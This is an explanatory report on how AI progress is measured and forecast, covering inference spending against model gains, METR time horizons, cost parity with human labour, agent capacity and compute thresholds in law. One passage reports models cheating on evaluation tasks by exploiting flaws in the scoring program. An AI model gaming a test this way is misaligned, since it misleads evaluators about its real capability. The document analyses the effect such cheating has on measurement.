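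Both calculations are correct. The new model alone adds 20 points, the higher budget alone adds 10, and the remaining 20 appear only when the two are combined. Splitting those remaining 20 points evenly gives 30 points to the model and 20 to spending, but the even split is a convention and isn't evidence about causes. The problem remains on a log-odds scale, where spending accounts for 24% or 56% of the gain, depending on the calculation.

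The order matters for particular decisions. A company that already pays for the high budget would gain 40 points by switching to the new model. One that already uses the new model at the low budget would gain 30 points by moving to the high budget. The two orders give the same results only when the models' inference-scaling curves are parallel, so that extra spending helps both models equally.

Published comparisons often give only two of the four scores, the old model's at its usual budget and the new model's at a much larger one. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), had three. He used Epoch AI's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several reasoning lengths, and treated the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its starting point. He drew a line through the newer model's scores and measured how far the older model fell below it at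 the same number of tokens. He called this gap the boost from reinforcement learning. The rest of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's method corrects the flaw in the even split by comparing the two models at equal token counts. But it switches models first and raises the budget second, and in the invented example that order attributed 30 of the 50 points to spending. Reversing the order requires the missing number, the older model's score with up to 30 times as many tokens. If the extra tokens would not have raised that score, counting spending first would attribute all 34 points on MATH level 5 to the new model. Repeated attempts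 and a majority vote would probably have raised it somewhat, so the share from spending lies between zero and 82%, and the data can't narrow that range further.

Ord knows that training made the longer reasoning useful. The order he chose suits his purpose, which is to find out how much of the improvement a user has to keep paying for. A user who won't pay for the longer reasoning does lose 28 of the 34 points, so his percentages are good evidence about running costs, but they are weaker evidence about where the capability came from.

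### Regressions that control for price

With data on many models, one can ask how fast scores rise when the cost of the test stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues did this by fitting two regressions to the same models. The first relates the score only to time:

logit(score) = α + β_t · t.

The second adds the price of running the benchmark:

logit(score) = α + β_t^(cost) · t + β_p · log(price).

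If the yearly trend is much smaller in the second regression, much of the apparent progress went along with higher spending. They ran both on all their models, on the Pareto sample from their price estimates and on the few models that set a new record score. The trends are in log-odds, or logits, per year:

| Benchmark | Sample | Data points | Trend | Trend with price controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
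| GPQA Diamond | All | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | Pareto | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record scores | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Pareto | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record scores | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Pareto | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Record scores | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

In the Pareto sample for GPQA Diamond, the trend falls from 1.30 to 0.68 when price is held constant. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. This drop is the basis for the paper's statement that "roughly half of measured progress is associated with increasing inference prices".

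The drop of 0.62 is the return to spending multiplied by the growth in spending. The estimated return is 0.57 logits per unit of log price, so log price must have risen by about 1.1 a year. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its other estimates are consistent with these only if the base is 10. In that case, the cost of running the test rose about 12-fold a year in this sample, and each tenfold increase added 0.57 logits, enough to raise a score from 50% to 64%.

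The "half" applies to one benchmark and one sample. In the other two Pareto samples, the trend falls by only 15–19%. Among the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, it doesn't fall at all because the estimated return to spending is close to zero, but seven models are too few to show that spending was irrelevant. On OTIS Mock AIME, the fit to five record-setting models implies that higher spending goes with lower scores. This is hard to believe and shows how unstable estimates from such small samples are. Gundlach and colleagues also compare the record-setters' trend of 1.00 with the price-controlled 0.68, which attributes about a third of progress to spending.

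Price is also an imperfect measure of inference compute. A larger model costs more per token and has usually been trained with more compute, so holding price constant removes some of the gain from training. But hardware gets cheaper each year, so the same price buys more compute, and part of the remaining 0.68 comes from cheaper hardware rather than better models.

The regression also assumes that every model has the same return to spending. Fitted to the four scores in the invented example, a regression of this form (with scores in points) would attribute 20 points to spending and 30 to the model, without showing that the split depends on which change is counted first. "Half of progress" is therefore a fair description of how price and score moved together on GPQA Diamond between April 2024 and November 2025. It doesn't establish that progress would have halved if budgets had stayed fixed,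 although the best scores below a given price did level off on that benchmark. On the mathematics benchmark, by contrast, a $0.10 model matched the score of an earlier $1.00 model after only about three months.

### Ord on the returns to reinforcement learning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model. Later models were trained with much more reinforcement learning, which might have raised their scores without making their answers longer. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that this kind of training gives poor returns.

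Ord's main evidence is OpenAI's original pair of charts for o1, which plot accuracy on AIME against the logarithm of compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference. Over a roughly 100-fold increase in compute, inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that the slope for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

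Ord's figure of 10,000 depends on how one extends the line. In log-odds, the slope for reinforcement learning is almost exactly half the slope for inference compute, which gives 10,000. Extending a straight line in percentage points gives about 4,000. Either way, the gain requires a very large increase in reinforcement learning compute, and a later OpenAI chart is consistent with this. Between the start of o1's training and the end of o3's, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy on a version of AIME from about 26% to 88%.

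Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute would match one of the hundredfold increases in pre-training compute between GPT models. Earlier estimates suggest that using 1,000 times as much inference compute gives the same benefit as using 100 times as much training compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same benefit, matching one such increase would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

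At first, these increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started so small. In Ord's illustration, raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute increases the total by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected that the other leading companies could make perhaps one more tenfold increase without adding much to the total, after which longer reasoning would be the main remaining way to turn compute into capability.

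### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord's argument in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) and agreed with much of it. He thinks that for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. He also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs, which users have to pay for every time.

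Denain disagrees about how long the cost stays high. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed roughly 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Denain estimates, very roughly, that costs generally fall 5–10× a year. At 10× a year, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Developers can lower costs by distilling the reasoning into smaller models and by training models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Denain adds that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle, and that models below some size may never make good general agents.

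He also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The compute axes had no numbers, so Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. In a separate study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scales, one algorithm had more than twice the slope of another. If the leading laboratories have made a similar improvement since o1, the factor of two that Ord found in the slope could have disappeared. No public data show whether they have.

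Ord and Denain are mostly describing different buyers when they discuss persistence. Denain's reply applies to buyers who can wait for an existing capability to get cheaper, but Ord's concern still holds for those who always want the newest one.

Ord's pessimism about reinforcement learning is less well supported, even if his exchange rate is right. If a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute, then under Epoch AI's allocation rule it should keep adding reinforcement learning until that uses half as much compute as all the model's inference. For a widely used model, that could be a very large training run. Further gains take a lot of compute at this rate, but they can still be worthwhile.

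Later results show that models have kept improving at equal spending, but not why. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher at the same token budgets. In the follow-up to Ord on Redwood Research's blog, time horizons kept growing almost as fast when spending was capped. Released models also differ in pre-training and data, so neither result isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Ord notes that outsiders who compare released models will overstate its contribution.

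### Extra spending measured in months

Another way to compare the two kinds of gain is to ask how long a user would have to wait for a better model to match the improvement from a larger budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes this comparison for AI research. In its benchmark, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second model writes and runs the code. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

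A model's *compute multiplier* compares it with the best of at least two human experts on each task. A model that matches the expert's result with half the experimental compute has a multiplier of 2. Across 20 models, the multiplier at the frontier doubled about every 3.0 months after December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn then gave one model, Claude Opus 5.0, more to spend on thinking. In their most expensive version, the model already ran at maximum effort and could not sit idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%. At one doubling every three months, the improvement is worth

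3.0 × log₂(1.38) ≈ 1.4 months

of progress. The result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the newer Opus 5.5, which cost less to run.

The estimate is imprecise. The interval around 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18. Even if the doubling time is exactly right, that range corresponds to anything from a loss of about three weeks to a gain of more than three months. The comparison also used only six of the eight tasks.

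The number of months also depends on how fast models are improving. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 14 months, the same factor of 1.38 would have been worth six and a half months. Extra spending saves less time when a much better model will arrive soon.

TasteVal limits experimental compute and elapsed time, but not the number of tokens a model can write within those limits. Nearly all the reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting, so if newer ones generate more reasoning tokens, part of the three-month doubling comes from higher inference spending. The conversion is still useful to someone deciding whether to pay more now or wait, but it doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

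### A test that separates the effects

The studies above each lack some of the data needed to separate the two gains. Ord compared one pair of models and had no results for the older one at a high budget. Gundlach and colleagues had many models but only the budgets that testers happened to use, and TasteVal varied the budget for only one model. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by half-year of release and found that later groups scored higher at the same token budgets, with no consistent change in how steeply scores rose with budget. If the steepness doesn't change, it doesn't matter whether gains from the model or from spending are counted first. But each of his curves joins different models at different budgets, so it doesn't show how a single model's score rises with budget. When McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget for fixed models, scores rose more steeply for newer models on several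 benchmarks.

A better test would run at least four successive generations of models from the same developer on the same new, unpublished tasks. Every model would have the same tools, software, number of submissions and feedback. Each would run at perhaps eight budgets, each three times the last, covering a range of about 2,000-fold. The lowest budget should be small enough to lower the newest model's score, and the highest should be large enough for the oldest model's score to level off. The evaluator would record both the tokens used and the cost in dollars.

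The analysis should then let each model m have its own return to spending:

logit(score) = a_m + b_m · log₁₀(budget).

If b_m is about the same for every generation, the order no longer matters on this scale. The new model's improvement is a_new − a_old at any budget, and dividing it by b_m gives the number of powers of ten by which the budget could shrink at the same score. If b_m rises from one generation to the next, the gain from a new model depends on the budget, and the evaluator should publish the whole grid of scores instead of a single percentage. A second round of tests with each developer's own software would show how much the result depends on the harness, which mattered more than the effort setting for GPT-6 Astra.

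Even this test would measure only the combined effect of pre-training, data and reinforcement learning in each new model. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to take one pre-trained model, save versions at several points during reinforcement learning, each with ten times as much training compute as the last, and run every version across the same range of budgets. Only the companies that train frontier models have those saved versions.

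## Which indicators suit which forecasts

Controlled tests that separate the model from the spending are rare, so forecasters have to work with published indicators. "When will AI be able to do this job?" can mean when AI first does it at any price, when AI does it for less than a person, when small developers have AI that can do it, or how much of the work AI can do at once. Each version calls for a different indicator:

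| Forecast question | Most useful indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When does a capability first appear? | Time horizon, checked against a capability index | Few long tasks, and few that need judgment |
| When is it cheaper than human labour? | Cost per success relative to human cost, and its yearly fall | The rate of fall varies greatly between tasks |
| When do small developers have it? | Delay behind the frontier at a fixed level | Different scales give different pictures of the gap |
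| How much AI work can happen at once? | Aggregate inference capacity | Measures running time, not useful results |

### When a capability first appears

METR's headline time horizons suit this question because cost hardly limits them. A forecaster extends the trend until it reaches the length of the task in question, and the result depends heavily on which models the trend includes. METR's January 2026 revision gives three doubling times:

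| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6× | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | February 2027 |

The dates in the last column start from Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's expanded task set. A working month of 167 hours is about five doublings longer. Later in 2026, AISI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, all put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month in July 2027.

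The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the estimated horizon doubled every 165 days on METR's old tasks and every 131 days on the expanded set, because the estimates for GPT-4 fell while those for newer models rose. GPT-5's estimated horizon grew by 55%, although the model had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

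All these dates are for 50% success. The 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizon, which puts it 2 to 2.6 doublings behind. If that ratio holds and horizons double every four months, models will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length eight to ten months after they reach 50%.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026, its set had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

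The human times are also less reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26.

Cheating is another source of error. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and did not consider them robust. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in five, exploits a flaw in the scoring program in two and fails in three. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 63% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a typical slope of 0.6 for METR's curve, discarding those attempts gives a horizon 1.8 times as long as counting them as failures, and counting them as successes gives one 2.7 times as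 long.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

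These second-hand figures give a rough check on the earlier trends. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026, horizons had doubled 2.9 times in the nine months or so since Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 3.2 months. That is close to the trend since 2024 and much faster than the one since 2019. But the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 alone (170 to 729 minutes) means the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.4 to 5.4 months, and the two horizons come from different task sets.

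### Work that a program cannot check

Models did less well on the new open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, so progress on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to progress on work that needs judgment.

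METR had already found signs of this problem. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and METR reports that their performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. If everyone in that sample were twice as slow as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The objection about unrealistic tasks is more serious for a forecast, because performance on realistic tasks could improve at a different rate.

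Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google. It reports that the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. Data from real work is closer to what most employers care about. However, this data covers only a few months, and little or none of it comes from Anthropic. It also depends on which tasks employees choose to give to AI, and those choices may change more slowly than what the models can do.

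Forecasts based on time horizons are therefore most reliable for software, mathematics and other work with a clear test of success. For other work, the dates in the table are better read as the earliest plausible ones.

### A capability index as a check

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of tests and doesn't require data on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier analysis, with data to the end of 2025, found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4, a gain that would take about 21 months at 14 points a year.

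The index is good for checking whether progress has sped up or slowed down, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do a particular job. Forecasting that also requires knowing what score corresponds to success at the job.

The index trend also depends on which models count. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data that used the company's own version of the index. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the released models alone could still fit a story in which the rate didn't change and Claude Mythos was a single jump. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems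 develop their own successors.)

METR listed reasons why the acceleration might be smaller than it looks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Released models suit forecasts of when the public can first use a capability. Internal models are more relevant to forecasts of when the capability first exists, but outsiders rarely have the data.

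### When AI becomes cheaper than people

A time horizon can show that a model is able to do a task long before anyone would pay it to. Suppose a model's cost per success is R times the cost of a person when the capability first appears, and that the model's cost falls by a factor of g each year. The two costs are equal after

t = ln R / ln g

years. If the task first costs 20 times the human price, a fall of 5× a year gives parity after about 1.9 years, and a fall of 10× a year gives it after about 1.3.

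| First cost, relative to a person | Parity if cost falls 5× a year | Parity if cost falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 20 times | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |

An error in the starting cost changes the forecast date fairly little. If the true figure is 40 times the human price instead of 20, parity comes five months later if the cost falls 5× a year, and under four months later if it falls 10× a year. The rate matters much more. At 1.6× a year, the rate of decline Gundlach and colleagues estimated for software across all models, parity would take more than six years.

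The example assumes that the rate, which researchers have measured on benchmarks, stays constant and applies to this task. Prices tend to fall fastest soon after a level of performance first appears, which could bring parity forward. The example also assumes that human wages and the required reliability don't change. If wages fall because AI competes for the same work, parity comes later.

The most doubtful assumption is that every part of the cost falls. Suppose a person charges $100 for the task, so the model starts at $2,000, and checking each result costs another $50. The model's own cost then has to fall to $50, instead of $100, to match the person's price. That takes 2.3 years if the cost falls 5× a year, or 1.6 years at 10×. If the check costs $100 or more, using the model never becomes cheaper than paying the person.

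On METR's own tasks, there may be no wait before a feasible task becomes affordable. The follow-up on Redwood Research's blog put the cost of successful runs near the 50% horizon at about 3% of the human cost. The 20-fold starting cost is more relevant to record results that need very large inference budgets, where the gap between what AI can do and what it can do affordably could be wide. If horizons double every four months and a task takes 1.3 years to become affordable, the longest feasible task grows about 15-fold in that time. If it takes 1.9 years, the growth is almost 50-fold.

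### When small developers catch up

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson et al., July 2026) asks whether developers on a small fixed budget will eventually match the largest ones. Better chips and algorithms raise everyone's effective compute, but frontier developers also spend more each year, so their effective compute grows faster. After t years, the small developer's effective compute is aᵗC₀ and the large developer's is bᵗC₀, where b > a > 1.

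Let P(C) be a performance measure that never falls as effective compute C rises. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure *meek* if the gap

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

shrinks to zero over time, whatever the growth rates. Otherwise they call it *mighty*.

On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between large and small developers eventually closes, though it can widen for years first. A benchmark score, for example, can't exceed 100%, so it approaches some maximum as compute grows. The large developer gets close to this maximum sooner, but the small developer approaches it too.

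If a measure has no upper limit, whether the gap between the developers keeps growing depends on how fast the measure rises with compute. Suppose the small developer's effective compute, C, grows tenfold a year and the large developer's a hundredfold, both starting from 1. After ten years they have 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰. If the measure is log₁₀ C, they score 10 and 20, and the gap grows by 1 every year. If the measure is log₁₀(log₁₀ C), they score 1 and 1.3 after ten years and 2 and 2.3 after 100 years, so the gap stays at 0.3.

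The double logarithm, log log C, is therefore the dividing line. An unbounded measure is meek exactly when

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞,

which means that it grows more slowly than log log C. (The theorem also requires the measure's slope against log log C to move steadily in one direction once C is large enough.) Very few useful unbounded measures grow that slowly. On Epoch AI's capability scale, for example, capability rises roughly in line with log C, so the gap between the two developers would keep growing.

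### The same progress on two scales

A success rate and a time horizon can come from the same errors, yet the success rate is meek and the horizon is mighty. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability ε, and one failed step ruins the task. The success rate is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task that a model completes with probability q has

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

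In this invented example, both developers start with a 1% chance of error at each step. The small developer halves its error rate every year, and the large developer cuts it to a quarter:

| Year | Small: success on a 100-step task | Large: success on a 100-step task | Small: 50% horizon | Large: 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 1 | 61% | 78% | 138 steps | 277 steps |
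| 2 | 78% | 94% | 277 steps | 1,109 steps |
| 3 | 88% | 98% | 554 steps | 4,436 steps |
| 5 | 97% | 99.9% | 2,218 steps | About 71,000 steps |

On the 100-step task, the gap between the large and small developers reaches 17 points after a year and shrinks to 3 points by year 5. Over the same period, the large developer's horizon grows from twice to 32 times the small developer's. A company that needs only the 100-step task will eventually have little reason to prefer the larger developer, while a company that wants to automate ever longer projects will have more reason every year.

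In chess, Bradley–Terry strength predicts results: a player with strength x beats one with strength y with probability x/(x + y). A program with ten times the human champion's strength beats the champion 91% of the time, and one with a thousand times the strength wins 99.9% of the time. Strength can keep rising, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that even a cheap smartphone can now beat any human, so further gains no longer matter for that purpose.

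Small developers can also fall further behind in time while the score gap shrinks. In the table, the small developer reaches the large developer's year-1 results in year 2, but it would need until year 10 to match those of year 5. The delay grows from one year to five, even though the gap on the 100-step task almost closes. A forecast of when small developers will have a particular capability should therefore use the delay rather than the score gap.

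Measured delays have been shorter than this model suggests. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that cheaper open-weight models have often reached the level of expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. However, open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets, and they can learn from the leading models' outputs. Delays could grow if frontier developers kept more of their methods secret. The theory also doesn't cover competitions in which only the best model wins, however small its lead.

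The same reasoning applies to two users who run one model with different inference budgets. Their benchmark scores converge because the scores have a ceiling. A time horizon has no ceiling in theory, but in Ord's charts it levels off as spending on a fixed model rises, so the user with the larger budget gains little by spending beyond a certain point.

### How much work AI can do at once

The number of AI agents that could run at once depends mainly on chips, and forecasters can estimate chip supply a year or two ahead. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) summarise an estimate from Epoch AI, starting with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used more than 90% of this memory, by value, in 2025.

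Li and Bye use projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could produce, measured in Nvidia GB300 equivalents. They multiply this by the number of agents one chip can run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports a result of 33 to 171 million agents at the level of today's frontier models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes that figure as the upper bound.

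An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, so it supplies as many hours as 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. The frontier agents would therefore supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

These totals hold only if all the hardware runs agents. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. If the same share of the compute ran agents, there would be 7 to 34 million of them, working as many hours as roughly 28 to 144 million people. Data centres may also take longer to build than the chips take to ship.

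Converting running time into human labour is much less certain. In an earlier estimate for OpenAI alone, Epoch AI got around 500 times fewer workers when it based the conversion on the computing speed of the human brain than when it used its main method. An hour of agent time can also be worth more or less than an hour of human work, because agents are faster but the quality of their work varies.

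Forecasters also cannot assume that more agents will solve harder problems. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with agents working in parallel and finds that they solve many problems sooner, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. He acknowledges that the data are still limited. If he is right, the number of agents is a good indicator of how many customers AI can serve, but a poor indicator of when it will make a difficult discovery.

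### Why inference capacity can outgrow compute

Counting chips by their peak speed can understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents. An agent has to keep a long record of its work in memory, so memory size, memory speed and the connections between chips matter as much as arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that peak 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6×.

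The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6× in a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1×. The calculation compares all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. It assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens of stored text and processes about 1,000 new tokens per request. By this measure, one GB300 does as much as eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips. In a test with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If other chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate is still right, but the estimate of absolute capacity is too high.

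Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should bring a gain of about 2.2× per chip, compared with the eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300. Growth in total computing capacity may be a better starting point for longer forecasts. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson puts this growth at about 3.3× a year since 2022.

Capacity also doesn't show whether customers will pay for the work. At current prices, the 20% of compute that Li and Bye assign to paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The two forecasts could both hold if the price of agent time fell fivefold, since the same work would then bring in $0.5 to $1.1 trillion. Otherwise, some of the capacity may have no buyers.

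### Combining indicators

The AI Futures Project uses time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue. It has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Witkin). Forecasters can extend the time horizon trend towards fully automated coding. Coding speed-up measures how much faster programmers work with AI, which tests whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real projects. Revenue shows how much customers will pay for the results.

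The indicators are useful together because they fail for different reasons. If time horizons rise but programmers don't get faster, METR's tasks are probably too unlike real work, as Naam argues. If programmers get faster but revenue doesn't grow, the time saved may be too small for customers to pay for, or competition may have pushed prices down. Revenue can also rise because more people use the same capability, so revenue growth is weak evidence of a new capability.

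Coding speed-up is hard to measure. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

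The three indicators may not be independent, so a forecaster should not treat their agreement as three separate confirmations. For example, better performance on coding tasks can raise all three while progress on work that needs judgment remains slow.

### Where compute inputs help and where they fail

Chip supply and the compute needed per token can support an estimate of how many copies of an AI would run and how fast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Whether the copies would be superintelligent is a separate question, for which the forecast relied on large gains in algorithms.

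Compute inputs are most useful for forecasting quantities closely tied to compute, such as how many agents chips can run or how many models will pass a training-compute threshold. Epoch AI has projected the latter to 2030 under different assumptions about investment. Compute inputs can also show when growth is likely to meet a physical or financial limit. Spending is a less precise guide because the total doesn't show how much goes to training, experiments or serving customers. This limits what can be inferred from the growth in Anthropic's compute spending, which has been about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

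Forecasts based on training compute fail when the capability gained from each unit of compute changes. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR attributes most of the acceleration, about 80% in its very uncertain central estimate, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. A forecast that extended the trend in training compute and assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress would have missed this acceleration.

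## Which indicators suit regulation and oversight

Some of the best indicators for forecasting are poor ones for regulation. Forecasters can revise their estimates when new data arrive, but regulators have to choose an indicator in advance and attach legal duties to it, and developers who know the rule can plan around it.

### What a regulator needs

A regulator needs to know an indicator's value before a model's release, because nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The indicator should be cheap to measure, since developers whose models pose little risk also have to check whether the rule applies. It should also be hard to evade and bear some relation to the harm the law aims to prevent.

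| Indicator | Known before release? | Cheap to measure? | Hard to evade? | Related to risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly, before training starts | Yes, for the developer | Partly | Loosely |
| Inference spending per task | No | Only for whoever runs the model | No | Only for particular tasks |
| Price | At launch | Yes | No | Weakly |
| Evaluated capability | After training | No | Partly | Most directly |

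Inference spending depends on users, who can split a large job between accounts or run an open model on their own chips. Price is even less suitable as a legal trigger, because a company can change it without changing the model. Evaluated capability is closest to what a regulator cares about, but the result depends on how the test is run, and a developer that wants a low score can test with a small budget.

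Training compute is the only one of these that a developer can estimate before training begins, which largely explains why legislators chose it.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute | Further test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the Commission can add smaller models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
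| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's rules cover *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines make exceptions for models that meet this test but can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

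The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it can't base that argument on its own safety measures. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.
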